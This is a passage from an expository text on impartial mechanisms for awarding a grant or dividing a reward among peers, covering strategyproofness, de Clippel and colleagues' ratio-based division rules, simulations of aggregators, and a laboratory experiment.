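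Preferences are *lexicographic*, meaning that an agent looks at the second consideration only if the first is tied. Let $p_j$ be agent $j$'s chance of getting the grant under one report and $p_j'$ her chance under another. Agent $i$ prefers the first report if $p_i > p_i'$. If $p_i = p_i'$, she prefers it when

$$w_f \sum_{j \in F_i} (p_j - p_j') \;-\; w_e \sum_{j \in E_i} (p_j - p_j') > 0,$$

where $F_i$ and $E_i$ are her friends and enemies, and $w_f$ and $w_e$ are positive weights. She doesn't care whether a friend is needy, only whether the friend gets the money.

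An agent cares first about her own chance of getting the grant, so a strategyproof rule must still be impartial. It must also keep her from helping her friends or hurting her enemies. Bloch and colleagues call a rule efficient if, when everyone is truthful and at least one agent is needy, the grant is certain to go to a needy agent.

Their first mechanism assumes that the planner knows who is neutral towards whom. It calculates the chance of each candidate $i$ as follows.

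1. Look only at the reports of agents who are neutral towards $i$. If any of them says that $i$ isn't needy, $i$ has no chance.
2. Otherwise, use the same reports to count the needy. An agent counts as needy if everyone in this set who is also neutral towards her says she is.
3. If the count is $z$, candidate $i$ gets the grant with probability $1/z$. If the candidates' chances add up to less than one, the planner keeps the grant with the remaining probability.

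An agent's report can therefore affect only the chances of people she is neutral towards, not her own or those of a friend or enemy. Reporting truthfully is then a dominant strategy, even if she cares more about a friend's success than her own.

Suppose Ana and Eva are friends, all other pairs are neutral, and only Dan is needy. If everyone is truthful, Dan gets the grant for certain. If Ana instead reports that Eva is needy and Dan is not, her report about Eva has no effect, and Eva's chance stays at zero. Her report about Dan does count, so the planner keeps the money. Ana can hurt Dan, but this doesn't help Eva, whereas it would under majority with default.

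The mechanism is efficient if, for every two agents, there is a third who is neutral towards both, which Bloch and colleagues call the intersection condition. They give a three-agent example of how efficiency can fail without it. Agents 1 and 2 are neutral towards each other, agent 3 is neutral towards no one, and only agent 1 is needy. Nobody's report on agent 3 counts, so she passes the first step automatically. If everyone reports truthfully, agents 1 and 3 each have a one-third chance of receiving the grant, and there is a one-third chance that the planner keeps it.

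Bribery is still possible, because it can make a neutral agent partial without the planner knowing. Suppose Dan and Eva are both needy, so each should have an even chance. If Eva pays Ben to report that Dan isn't needy, Dan drops out at the first step and is no longer counted when Eva's chance is determined. This single bribe raises her chance from one half to one. The mechanism also relies on neutral agents being honest when they have no reason to be.

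Enemies can also judge one another. In a second mechanism, the planner fixes one agent $k$ who gets whatever probability the others don't. A report on any other candidate counts only if it comes from someone who is an enemy of both that candidate and $k$. If such an agent blocks one enemy, the probability goes to other enemies of hers, possibly including $k$, so her enemies' total probability doesn't change and she gains nothing. The mechanism is efficient if any two agents other than $k$ have a common enemy who is also an enemy of $k$. A third mechanism does the same with friends.

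### When the planner doesn't know who is friends with whom

These mechanisms depend on knowing the group's relationships, some of which people have reasons to hide. Bloch and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no rule for four or more agents is both strategyproof and efficient, even if the agents report their relationships along with who is needy.

The proof for four agents compares two situations. In situation A, only agent 1 is needy, agents 1 and 2 are enemies, and all other pairs are neutral. In situation B, only agent 4 is needy, agents 3 and 4 are enemies, and all other pairs are neutral. Suppose a strategyproof and efficient rule exists.

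- Start with the truthful reports for A, under which agent 1 wins for certain. Let agent 1 switch to her report for B. She can't change her own chance, so she still wins. Now let agent 2 switch as well. If this lowered agent 1's chance, agent 2 would have a reason to lie in A, where they are enemies. So agent 1 still wins.
- Start with the truthful reports for B, under which agent 4 wins for certain. Let agent 4, and then agent 3, switch to their reports for A. By the same reasoning, agent 4 still wins.

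Both paths end at the same profile, with agents 1 and 2 reporting B and agents 3 and 4 reporting A. Agents 1 and 4 can't both be certain to win, so no such rule exists. The impossibility comes entirely from the planner not knowing the relationships, because both situations satisfy the intersection condition and a planner who knew them could have used the first mechanism in either one.

Bloch and colleagues then compare two strategyproof fallbacks. Let $q$ be the probability that each agent is needy. A plain lottery among all the agents would therefore pick a needy one with probability $q$.

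The first is a *random dictatorship*. The planner draws one agent at random and gives the grant to one of her friends, choosing a needy one if she has any. If she has no friends, the grant goes to someone neutral, and if she has no one neutral either, it goes to an enemy. The order matters because a rule that started with enemies would tempt her to list a friend as an enemy. If she has $f$ friends, the chance that at least one is needy is $1-(1-q)^f$. With $q = 0.3$, that is 30 percent for one friend, which is no better than the plain lottery, 51 percent for two and about 66 percent for three.

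In the second fallback, the planner draws two candidates at random and the others vote between them. Voters support a friend over a neutral agent and a neutral agent over an enemy, and they consider need only when both candidates are friends, both are neutral or both are enemies. With two candidates, the chance of a needy winner can't exceed $1-(1-q)^2$, or 51 percent in the example. But it is always above $q$ if the group contains at most two of the three kinds of relationship. So the random dictatorship is at least as good if everyone has two or more friends, while the vote between two candidates is safer if friendships are scarce.

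The results are sharper if friends of friends are friends, enemies of enemies are friends, and friends of enemies are enemies. Sociologists call this *structural balance*. A group of at least four then splits into clusters that are neutral towards one another, and each cluster is either one circle of friends or two hostile camps. If the planner knows the relationships, a strategyproof and efficient rule exists if and only if the whole group is one circle of friends or has at least three clusters. A department divided into two hostile camps, with no one outside them, can't have such a rule even if everybody knows who belongs to which camp.

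### Truth as the best reply to truth

Some economists ask for less than strategyproofness. A mechanism is *ex post incentive compatible* if truth is best for each agent when all the others are truthful. With $m_i^*$ as agent $i$'s truthful report and $m_{-i}^*$ as the truthful reports of the others, the condition is

$$u_i(f_i(m_i^*, m_{-i}^*)) \ge u_i(f_i(m_i, m_{-i}^*))$$

for every report $m_i$ and every true state of affairs. Strategyproofness would require the same inequality for all possible reports of the others, true or false.

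Olckers and Walsh illustrate the weaker condition with a ranking of three people. Suppose Ana is truly first, Ben second and Cleo third, and all three know it. Each reports the full order, and the planner settles each pair by majority. If Ana and Cleo are truthful, they outvote Ben on every pair, and he comes second whatever he reports. The same holds for each of the others, so no one gains by lying alone. But the rule is not impartial, because if Cleo falsely puts Ben above Ana, Ben can come first by doing the same. Cleo is last either way, so she loses nothing by doing Ben this favour.

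It matters that each person reports the full order. Suppose instead that each compares only the other two. Ana puts Ben above Cleo, Ben puts Cleo above Ana, and Cleo puts Ana above Ben, so the reports form a circle. If exactly one of them is lying, it could be any of the three.

| Who is lying | True order | The liar's true place |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cleo, Ana, Ben | Second |
| Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Second |
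| Cleo | Ben, Cleo, Ana | Second |

The planner can't tell which one is true. To ensure that no liar gains, the rule must put none of the three above second place, but someone has to come first. Amorós and colleagues use this argument to prove that no mechanism can produce the true ranking of three moderately selfish agents in dominant strategies. With three agents, each one's preferences depend only on the true order of the other two, so her dominant strategy can reveal at most that order.

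In *Friend-based Ranking*, Bloch and Olckers (2018) extend the idea to networks in which people can compare only themselves and their friends. They prove that a planner can use all of this information in an ex post incentive compatible way if and only if every two friends have a friend in common. Two friends can't settle their order alone. Suppose they belong in the bottom two places and each claims to be above the other. The planner should rank the liar last so that lying doesn't help, but can't tell who is lying and can't rank both last. If a common friend also reports on them, at least three people have compared the pair, and the planner can ignore a lone dissenter. Bloch and Olckers make the strong assumption that nobody benefits from a friend's high rank.

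The weaker condition also allows equilibria with a false ranking. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all report the reverse of the true order, none of them can change the result alone, so Ana stays last. Amorós and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in which every equilibrium gives the true ranking. In their mechanism for three agents, whenever the result is wrong, some agent can put the other two in the right order without changing her own position. She will do so because she slightly prefers the true order.

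A mechanism can produce the true ranking even when some reports are false. In the mechanism that Amorós and colleagues propose for four or more professors, three professors each announce a place for a fourth professor's student, and if all three name the same place, the student comes last. Suppose he is truly third of five. If all three say so, he comes fifth. In the paper's equilibrium, one professor says third, the other two say fifth, and the student comes third. Amorós and colleagues admit that the rule isn't very intuitive, but explain that they need it to rule out false equilibria.

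All these results assume that people make no mistakes about one another, so a contradiction proves someone lied. In *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021), Bloch and Olckers instead allow people to misjudge how their friends compare. Two honest reports can then conflict, and a planner who punishes whoever disagrees with the rest may be punishing an honest mistake.

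## Formulas for dividing a reward by peer reports

The rule for dividing 300 dollars, under which each partner splits 100 dollars between the other two, extends to groups of any size. In *Social Justice and Individual Choice*, Young (1994) gives each of $n$ people $1/n$ of the sum to divide among the others. He wanted an impartial way to turn people's different views of fairness into a single division, and he called impartiality "reliability".

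Young proved that this is the only rule that is reliable, treats everyone alike, bases each person's share only on reports about that person, and respects unanimous ratios. The last condition means that if everyone else reports the same ratio between two people's shares, and the two people's reports about each other are also in that ratio, then the shares they receive must be in that ratio.

He tried the rule on the membership dues of IIASA, a research institute with fourteen member countries. One researcher from each country said what ratio of payments would be fair among the other thirteen. Russia was paying three times as much as Japan at the time, but all but two of the researchers who judged both countries thought Japan should pay at least as much as Russia.

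The rule can override a division everyone agrees on. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 2,100 dollars to divide, and their reports all fit a division in which Ana gets a half, Ben a third and Cleo a sixth. Each has 700 dollars to hand out.

| Who divides | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | $467 | $233 |
| Ben | $525 | – | $175 |
| Cleo | $420 | $280 | – |
| Total | $945 | $747 | $408 |
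| Agreed division | $1,050 | $700 | $350 |

Ana gets too little because she controls a third of the money and can't receive any of it. The distortion is smaller in a large group. If one of fourteen members deserves half of the money and the others deserve equal parts of the rest, the rule gives that member about 48 percent.

### Reports as ratios

De Clippel and colleagues wanted rules that carry out an agreed division in full. In their model, each agent reports only the ratios in which the others should share the reward. Let $r^k_{ij}$ be agent $k$'s view of how many times as much agent $i$ deserves as agent $j$. For example, $r^1_{23} = 2$ means that agent 1 thinks agent 2 deserves twice as much as agent 3. An agent's ratios must be consistent, so if she thinks Ben deserves twice as much as Cleo, and Cleo three times as much as Dan, she must report that Ben deserves six times as much as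 Dan.

An agent doesn't report what share of the reward the others deserve together, because that would amount to a claim for herself. If Ana said that Ben and Cleo together deserved 60 percent, she would be claiming the other 40 percent for herself.

A profile is *consensual* if some division of the whole sum agrees with every reported ratio. A rule is consensual if it carries out that division whenever one exists. A rule is *exact* if its payments always add up to the whole sum.

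With four or more agents, a profile is consensual if everyone who compares the same two people reports the same ratio. With three agents, each pair has only one judge, so two reports can't contradict each other directly. The three ratios are consensual if and only if

$$r^1_{23}\, r^2_{31}\, r^3_{12} = 1.$$

A consensual rule may divide the reward in any way if the judges disagree even slightly. No rule can meet the stronger requirement of respecting every ratio on which all the judges of a pair agree, even if they disagree about other pairs. Suppose Ana says Ben deserves twice as much as Cleo, Ben says Cleo deserves twice as much as Ana, and Cleo says Ana deserves twice as much as Ben. Each pair has only one judge, so there is no disagreement about any pair, but no division satisfies all three ratios.

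### The only rule for three agents

If the shares $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ add up to one, agent 1's share can be written as

$$x_1 = \frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2 + x_3} = \frac{1}{1 + x_3/x_1 + x_2/x_1}.$$

Agent 2 reports a view of $x_3/x_1$, and agent 3 reports a view of $x_2/x_1$. Putting their reports into the formula, and doing the same for the other two agents, gives

$$f_1 = \frac{1}{1 + r^2_{31} + r^3_{21}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{1}{1 + r^3_{12} + r^1_{32}}, \qquad f_3 = \frac{1}{1 + r^1_{23} + r^2_{13}}.$$

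This rule is impartial because the formula for each agent's share doesn't use her own report, and it is consensual by construction. De Clippel and colleagues prove that it is the only three-agent rule with both properties.

1. Take any impartial and consensual rule and any three reports. Agent 3 has compared agent 2 with agent 1, and agent 2 has compared agent 1 with agent 3. Multiplying their ratios gives an implied comparison of agents 2 and 3, $r^3_{21}\, r^2_{13}$.
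2. Replace agent 1's report with this implied ratio. The three reports now fit together, so the rule must carry out the division they describe, in which agent 1 gets $1/(1 + r^2_{31} + r^3_{21})$.
3. Only agent 1's report has changed. By impartiality, she must have had the same share before the change.

The same argument fixes the shares of agents 2 and 3, so the rule has no freedom left.

Now let Ana, Ben and Cleo be agents 1, 2 and 3, and apply the formula to their 2,100 dollars. If their reports all fit shares of $1/2$, $1/3$ and $1/6$, the rule pays exactly that. Suppose Ana instead reports that Ben and Cleo deserve the same, so that $r^1_{23}$ falls from 2 to 1. Then

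$$f_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \frac13 + \frac23} = \frac12, \qquad f_2 = \frac{1}{1 + \frac32 + 1} = \frac27, \qquad f_3 = \frac{1}{1 + 1 + 3} = \frac15.$$

Ana still gets 1,050 dollars. Ben's payment falls from 700 to 600 dollars and Cleo's rises from 350 to 420, which leaves 30 dollars, or about 1.4 percent of the money, unpaid.

To see how much goes unpaid in general, let $t = r^1_{23}\, r^2_{31}\, r^3_{12}$, the product that equals one when the reports are consensual. Adding the three shares and simplifying gives

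$$1 - (f_1 + f_2 + f_3) = f_1 f_2 f_3\, \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the rule never pays out more than the available sum. The right-hand side is zero only if $t = 1$, so the rule pays out all of it only when the reports are consensual. In the example, $t = 1/2$ and the unpaid fraction is $1/70$.

This also proves that no rule for three agents is impartial, consensual and exact, because the only impartial and consensual rule isn't exact. If the agents are sharing a bill instead of a profit, the same rule collects too little.

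The loss can be large. When Ana, Ben and Cleo each report a ratio of two in a circle, as above, each gets $2/7$ of the sum and $1/7$ is lost. If they report ratios of ten, each gets about 9 percent and 73 percent is lost. Tideman and Plassmann (2008), in *Paying the partners*, studied how much of the sum the rule leaves unpaid, and Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), in *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, later tested the rule in the laboratory.

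### Why the leftover can't go back to the partners

The obvious remedy is to scale up the three shares so that they add to one. In the example, the rule paid out 2,070 of the 2,100 dollars, so every payment would be multiplied by $2{,}100/2{,}070$.

| | All reports agree | Ana calls Ben and Cleo equal | The same reports, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,050 | $1,050 | $1,065 |
| Ben | $700 | $600 | $609 |
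| Cleo | $350 | $420 | $426 |
| Unpaid | $0 | $30 | $0 |

Ana now gains 15 dollars by misreporting her opinion of Ben and Cleo. Her report isn't in the formula for her own share, but it affects their shares and therefore the total that rescaling divides by. Splitting the leftover 30 dollars equally has the same defect, since Ana would get 10 of them. The leftover money has to go to someone outside the group, such as a charity, or back to whoever supplied it.

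### Three agents who must pay out everything

Partners may not be willing to give money away whenever they disagree. But if they insist on an exact and impartial rule, it will sometimes override a division they agree on. Knoblauch (2008) proved in *Three-agent Peer Evaluation* that every such rule for three agents underpays someone by at least a third of the whole sum for some consensual profile.

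The argument is short if each agent has only two possible reports. The three agents sit in a circle, and each gives all the credit either to her left neighbour (L) or to her right neighbour (R). Agent $i$'s share is $h_i(s, t)$ when her left neighbour reports $s$ and her right neighbour reports $t$. Both neighbours give her all the credit when $s = R$ and $t = L$.

1. If everyone reports L, the shares add up to one, so the three values $h_i(L, L)$ add up to one. The same is true of the three values $h_i(R, R)$.
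2. Agent $i$'s share is whatever the other two don't get. Hold her own report fixed. By impartiality, her left neighbour's share then depends only on her right neighbour's report, and the other way round. Her share is therefore a sum of two terms, one for each neighbour's report, which implies $h_i(R, L) + h_i(L, R) = h_i(L, L) + h_i(R, R)$.
3. Adding these equations for the three agents gives a total of two on the right. Since no share is negative, the three values $h_i(R, L)$ add up to at most two.

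So at least one agent gets no more than two thirds even when both of the others think she deserves everything.

Knoblauch also gives a rule that never misses by more than a third. Her formula for agent 1 is

$$F_1 = \frac16\left(2 + \frac{1 - r^2_{31}}{1 + r^2_{31}} + \frac{1 - r^3_{21}}{1 + r^3_{21}}\right),$$

which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac13\left(\frac{1}{1 + r^2_{31}} + \frac{1}{1 + r^3_{21}}\right).$$

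The fraction $1/(1 + r^2_{31})$ is the share agent 1 would get if agent 2 divided some money between agents 1 and 3. The formula is therefore the three-agent case of Young's rule, in which each agent hands out a third of the money. No exact and impartial rule for three agents does better by Knoblauch's measure.

The rule's error comes close to the full third only in extreme cases. In one, a partner did nearly everything and gets slightly less than two thirds. In another, a partner did very little but far more than one of her colleagues. For example, if Ben did nearly all the work, Ana a little and Cleo next to nothing, Ben can only compare Ana with Cleo, so almost all of the third he divides goes to Ana.

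A rule with the best worst case need not be best on average. Boudreau and Knoblauch (2011), in *Dividing profits three ways*, therefore look for exact and impartial rules for three agents with the smallest average deviation from consensual divisions. If the rule treats the agents alike, the problem comes down to choosing one function. An agent's share is then $g(x) + g(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the ratios in which her two colleagues compare the other agent with her, and exactness requires

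$$g(x) + g(1/x) = \tfrac13 .$$

Young's rule uses $g(x) = 1/(3 + 3x)$. Boudreau and Knoblauch solve a simple version of the problem exactly with the calculus of variations, a technique for finding the best function instead of the best number. They solve three versions approximately with a numerical method. Which rule is best on average depends on how often each pattern of merit occurs, so the best rule for partners who usually contribute about equally may be poor where one partner usually does most of the work.

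The 2019 talk *A New Approach to Impartial Division* presented another method that always allocates the whole dollar. When the reports agree on a division, the method may produce a different one, but the speaker gave estimates to show that the difference can't be very large.

### Combining ratios in larger groups

With four agents, changing one report can no longer make every profile consensual. If Cleo and Dan disagree about how Ana compares with Ben, they still disagree whatever Ana reports. The uniqueness proof therefore fails, and many rules are both impartial and consensual.

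De Clippel and colleagues start by extending the three-agent formula. In a group of $n$, each pair of agents has $n - 2$ judges. An *aggregator* $\varphi$ combines their ratios into one. It must treat the judges alike, vary continuously, never fall when a judge's ratio rises, and return the common value if they all agree. Agent $i$'s share is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \varphi(r_{ji})},$$

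where $\varphi(r_{ji})$ combines all the reports on how agent $j$ compares with agent $i$. Agent $i$ makes no such report herself, so the rule is impartial.

The choice of aggregator determines whether the shares can add up to more than the reward. Suppose Cleo thinks Ana and Ben deserve the same, while Dan thinks Ben deserves four times as much as Ana. Suppose also that everyone who judges Cleo or Dan puts them so far behind Ana and Ben that their shares are negligible. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals.

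| Aggregator | Ben relative to Ana (reports 1 and 4) | Ana relative to Ben (reports 1 and ¼) | Product | Paid out per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | $0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | $1.00 |
| Largest report | 4 | 1 | 4 | $0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | $1.10 |

The harmonic mean fails because it shrinks the ratio in both directions, so that Ana and Ben each look better against the other than the reports justify. De Clippel and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind never overpays if and only if its aggregator satisfies

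$$\varphi(z)\,\varphi(1/z) \ge 1$$

for every list of ratios $z$, where $1/z$ is the list of their reciprocals. The example explains why the condition is necessary. When two agents are entitled to practically everything, their shares are $1/(1+u)$ and $1/(1+v)$, with $u$ and $v$ the two combined ratios, and these add up to more than one exactly when $uv < 1$. To show that the condition is also sufficient, de Clippel and colleagues prove by induction on the number of agents that the shares add up to at most one whenever every such product is at least one.

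The median passes the test if the number of judges is odd. If it is even, there are two middle reports. Always taking the higher one or their geometric mean is safe, but always taking the lower one can overpay.

Among the aggregators that pass, the geometric mean wastes less than the arithmetic mean. It is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so every agent's share is at least as high. The arithmetic mean, however, pays out the whole sum only if the profile is consensual. De Clippel and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because partners who discuss their views before they report have a collective reason to agree. The reason is only collective, since no partner can raise her own share by changing her report. No aggregator can have both advantages. If $\varphi(z)\,\varphi(1/z)$ always equals one, no other aggregator is less wasteful, but the whole sum is also paid out in some cases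 of disagreement.

### What singles out these rules

The formula with aggregated ratios is only one of the ways to generalise the three-agent rule. De Clippel and colleagues show that a further requirement, separability, leads to it. They call an impartial rule *separable* if the effect of changing the reports on one pair doesn't depend on the reports on other pairs. For example, suppose the judges change their comparisons of Ben with Ana in a way that leaves Ana's share unchanged. Under a separable rule, the same change would also leave her share unchanged if the judges had different views of how she compares with Cleo and Dan.

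Their theorem covers groups of four or more. An impartial rule has the formula above, with an aggregator that passes the test, if and only if it is consensual, separable and continuous, never overpays, treats all agents alike, and never lowers an agent's share when a colleague rates her higher.

The hard part of the proof is showing that every rule with these properties must follow the formula. This part uses the same trick as the proof for three agents.

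1. For any set of reports comparing Ben with Ana, find the single ratio that would give Ana the same share if all the judges reported it. This defines the aggregator.
2. Replace the judges' actual ratios with that single ratio. By separability, Ana's share stays the same whatever the judges say about her and the others. Do the same for Cleo and then for Dan.
3. The judges now agree about how everyone compares with Ana. Choose a report for Ana that fits theirs. This makes the profile consensual, so the rule must pay Ana the share given by the formula, and by impartiality her own report made no difference to it.

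None of the conditions is redundant. For example, equal division meets all of them except consensuality, and the average of the arithmetic-mean and geometric-mean rules meets all except separability.

No rule in this family is exact, so a group that wants to pay out the whole reward has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. The exact rules that de Clippel and colleagues propose are not separable. That seems a small loss, since partners dividing a profit have a much less obvious reason to want separability than to want the whole profit paid out.

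### Making someone the residual claimant

The rule can give the leftover only to a partner whose report it ignored when calculating the leftover's size. De Clippel and colleagues use this idea to build exact rules for groups of four or more.

1. Cut the sum into $n$ equal parts and assign each part to a different agent, its *residual claimant*.
2. For each part, discard the residual claimant's report.
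3. Use the remaining reports to calculate a share of that part for everyone else, with the formula for aggregated ratios.
4. Give the residual claimant whatever is left of the part.
5. Add up what each agent gets from all the parts, which is the same as averaging her shares of them.

When agent $j$ is the residual claimant, agent $i$'s share of that part is

$$g_i^{-j} = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi(r_{ji}) + \sum_{k \neq i,j} \psi(r_{ki}^{-j})}.$$

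The pair $i$ and $j$ still has all of its $n - 2$ judges, because agent $j$ never compares herself with anyone. Every other pair has lost agent $j$ as a judge, so the aggregator $\psi$ combines only $n - 3$ reports. Agent $i$'s overall share is

$$f_i = \frac1n\left(1 - \sum_{j \neq i} g_j^{-i}\right) + \frac1n \sum_{j \neq i} g_i^{-j}.$$

The first term is what remains of her own part, and the second is what she gets from the others.

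Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan have $2,400 to divide, in four parts of $600, and use the arithmetic mean. Ben, Cleo and Dan each think that everyone they judge deserves the same amount. Ana thinks Ben deserves three times as much as either Cleo or Dan.

| Residual claimant | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | Dan gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Ben | $150 | $210 | $120 | $120 |
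| Cleo | $150 | $200 | $150 | $100 |
| Dan | $150 | $200 | $100 | $150 |
| Total | $600 | $760 | $520 | $520 |

In the third row, Cleo is the residual claimant, so the rule discards her report. Ana and Dan compare Cleo with Ben and report ratios of $1/3$ and 1, which average $2/3$. Only Dan is left to compare Ana with Ben, and he reports 1. Only Ana is left to compare Dan with Ben, and she reports $1/3$. Ben's share is therefore $1/(1 + \frac23 + 1 + \frac13) = 1/3$, or 200 dollars. The same calculation gives Ana 150 dollars and Dan 100, and Cleo gets the remaining 150.

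Ana gets 600 dollars in total, as she would if she agreed with the others that everyone deserves the same. Her different report moves money from Cleo and Dan to Ben, and the rule pays out all 2,400 dollars.

The rule is impartial because none of an agent's payments depends on her own report. In the parts assigned to others, her share depends only on comparisons that involve her, and only other agents make those. In her own part, she gets what remains after the others are paid, and their payments are calculated without her report. The remainder is never negative if both aggregators pass the test against overpayment. If all reports agree on a division, the other agents get their agreed shares of each part, which leaves the residual claimant with hers.

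With three agents, the construction fails at the third step. If the rule discards Cleo's report, no one is left to compare Ana with Ben.

Different aggregators give different rules under this construction, and no single rule is best. Averaging any two exact, impartial and consensual rules also gives a rule with all three properties. De Clippel and colleagues also describe a variant for four agents that uses no aggregator. It calculates a separate share from each judge's report and averages the shares.

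### Near-agreement, missing views and a single enemy

Exact agreement among four or more people is rare, so a rule that worked well only under perfect consensus would be of little practical use. The exact rules of de Clippel and colleagues also work well when people nearly agree. If every reported ratio is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the corresponding ratio in some division, the rule's result differs from that division by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

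The rules also work when agents can't judge everyone, as long as every pair has at least two judges, because the aggregator can combine whatever reports there are. In a firm with several offices, people could leave out colleagues they have never worked with.

The basic model doesn't allow anyone to report that a colleague deserves nothing. De Clippel and colleagues extend it to allow such reports, which raises the problem of spite. They point out in their 2006 working paper that, with the arithmetic mean, the inexact rule lets any agent alone reduce another's share to zero. If Ana reports that Dan deserves nothing, her ratio of Ben to Dan is infinite, and so is the average of that ratio with any other report.

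The exact rule limits the damage. Suppose Ben, Cleo and Dan think everyone deserves the same, and Ana agrees except that she gives Dan nothing. Dan gets nothing from the parts assigned to Ben and Cleo, but he gets 150 dollars from Ana's part, where her report doesn't count, and about 107 dollars as the residual claimant of his own. His total falls from 600 to about 257 dollars. With the arithmetic mean, an agent gets nothing under the exact rule only if all the others say she deserves nothing and agree on how to divide the money among themselves.

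That protects Dan from losing everything, but a single hostile report still costs him more than half of his money.

### Which aggregator is most accurate

The theorems allow many aggregators. The 2006 working paper, which had Plassmann as a fourth author, compares them by simulation. It assumes that each agent has a correct share, such as her actual contribution to the profit, and that the others judge it honestly but with errors. A division rule then estimates the correct shares, and a good aggregator keeps the errors in these estimates small.

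The simulations draw each agent's opinion at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways to divide a whole, centred on the correct shares. They cover groups of four, five and six agents and two levels of error. At the high level, an agent judging someone who deserves half of what she is dividing is equally likely to report any share from zero to one. At the low level, her reports have a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The simulations make 10,000 draws for each combination of correct shares, and groups of five have 960 combinations. They measure accuracy by the mean square error, the average squared difference between the share the rule awards and the correct one.

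All four aggregators in the comparison turned out to be biased, and which one was most accurate depended on the size of the group.

| Aggregator | Four agents | Five or six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest report | Most accurate for medium shares | Gets worse, especially when opinions are accurate |
| Arithmetic mean | In between | Most accurate overall |
| Geometric mean | Most accurate for very small and very large shares | Almost as good as the arithmetic mean |
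| Median | Same as the geometric mean | Almost as good as the arithmetic mean |

Taking the largest report works badly in bigger groups because it always selects the most inflated of a growing number of opinions. The arithmetic mean improves with more judges because their errors partly cancel out.

These results assume that everyone is honest, and the working paper notes that the ranking may change if some agents are malicious. If the formula uses the largest report, any agent can push another's share down to the minimum. Both means are also open to serious manipulation. The median is highly resistant, because one extreme report can move it no further than the neighbouring reports. In a group of five or six, the median is also nearly as accurate as the arithmetic mean, so it is probably the safer choice if the partners don't trust one another.

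## Reward division in the laboratory, and payment schemes that reward honesty

The simulations in the previous section assume that partners judge one another honestly. Under an impartial rule they have no selfish reason to be dishonest, but only an experiment can show whether they are honest. Gantner and Kerschbamer tested this with more than 600 participants, using the three-agent rule of de Clippel and colleagues. Their motivating case was three municipalities in Tyrol that agreed to give up land and water for a power plant before deciding how to split the operator's payment. Each gave up a different mix of the two, and there was no obvious way to compare their contributions.

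### A quiz and four rules

Each participant took a general-knowledge quiz in a cohort of six. The best two in a cohort earned 4 points, the middle two 3 and the last two 2. The experimenters then formed groups of three, with one member from each cohort, and turned the members' points into a joint sum:

$$S = 12 + p_A \cdot p_B \cdot p_C .$$

Partners with 2, 3 and 4 points therefore had 36 to divide. The other groups had 24 (from 2, 2 and 3 points) or 60 (from 3, 4 and 4). The partners knew one another's points but not how well each had done in the quiz, and the multiplication made it hard to say how much of the amount each partner had produced. Gantner and Kerschbamer chose this design to make people disagree about what was fair.

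Before hearing about any rule, the participants said how they would divide the sum fairly, knowing that their answers would not affect their earnings. Each group then used three rules in random order and learned the results only at the end. In extra sessions, 144 participants also used a fourth rule. Participants earned 25 cents a point under every rule.

| Rule | What each partner reports | What she gets |
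|---|---|---|
| Own-claim rule | Her own fair share | Her claim, minus a fine if the claims add up to too much |
| Impartial rule | The ratio between the other two partners' shares | Her share under the three-agent formula |
| Greed rule | A full division, including her own share | Her claim, if the money lasts until her turn |
| Averaging rule | A full division, including her own share | The average of the three amounts assigned to her |

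The own-claim rule comes from a 1981 paper by the economist G. E. Mumy. Each partner is fined 1.1 times the amount by which the total claims exceed the sum, so three partners together lose 3.3 points for every point of excess.

The greed rule, which Brams and Taylor proposed in 1994, also pays all claims if there is enough money. Otherwise, it measures each partner's greed by how far her claim exceeds the average the other two assign to her, and pays the least greedy first. Suppose 36 points are available. Ana claims 12 and her partners think she deserves 9, Ben claims 12 and his partners agree, and Cleo claims 16 and her partners think she deserves 14. Ben gets his 12, Cleo gets her 16, and Ana gets the remaining 8.

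Ana can do better by lowering her report on Cleo. If she gives Cleo 3 fewer points and Ben 3 more, the average for Cleo falls to 12.5 and Cleo's greed rises from 2 to 3.5, above Ana's 3. Ana is then ahead of Cleo in the queue and gets her full 12.

### What partners reported and what they got

The participants' views of a fair division favoured themselves. For groups with 36 points to divide, the averages were as follows.

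| | Partner with 2 points | Partner with 3 points | Partner with 4 points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to points | 8 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Fair share in her own view | 10.22 | 12.64 | 16.36 | 39.22 |
| Fair share in her partners' view | 8.61 | 11.48 | 14.30 | 34.39 |
| Paid under the own-claim rule | 6.40 | 8.75 | 10.75 | 25.90 |
| Paid under the greed rule | 9.25 | 12.07 | 13.84 | 35.16 |

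Low contributors tended to favour equal division, while high contributors preferred division in proportion to points. Each group could therefore appeal to a recognised standard of fairness that suited it.

This bias led to large losses under the own-claim rule, which paid out between 71 and 80 percent of the sum on average, depending on the sum's size. In more than half of the groups, the claims added up to more than the sum. Even moderate exaggeration leads to large fines under this rule. If the three partners in the table had claimed exactly what they considered fair, they would have exceeded the sum by 3.22 points and lost 10.6 points in fines.

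The impartial rule paid out 98 to 99 percent of the sum to be divided. When two partners had contributed different numbers of points, the median report matched the ratio of their points exactly, in every role and for every size of sum. When they had contributed equal numbers, about nine in ten participants reported a ratio of one. The payments lay between what people had thought fair for themselves and what their partners had thought fair for them.

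The high payout is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the three-agent formula leaves little money unpaid when reports conflict moderately. By the formula in the previous section, the unpaid share of the sum is at most $(1-t)^2/(27t)$, where $t$ is the product of the three reported ratios and equals one under full agreement. If the reports are inconsistent by a factor of two ($t = 2$ or $t = 1/2$), less than 2 percent goes unpaid.

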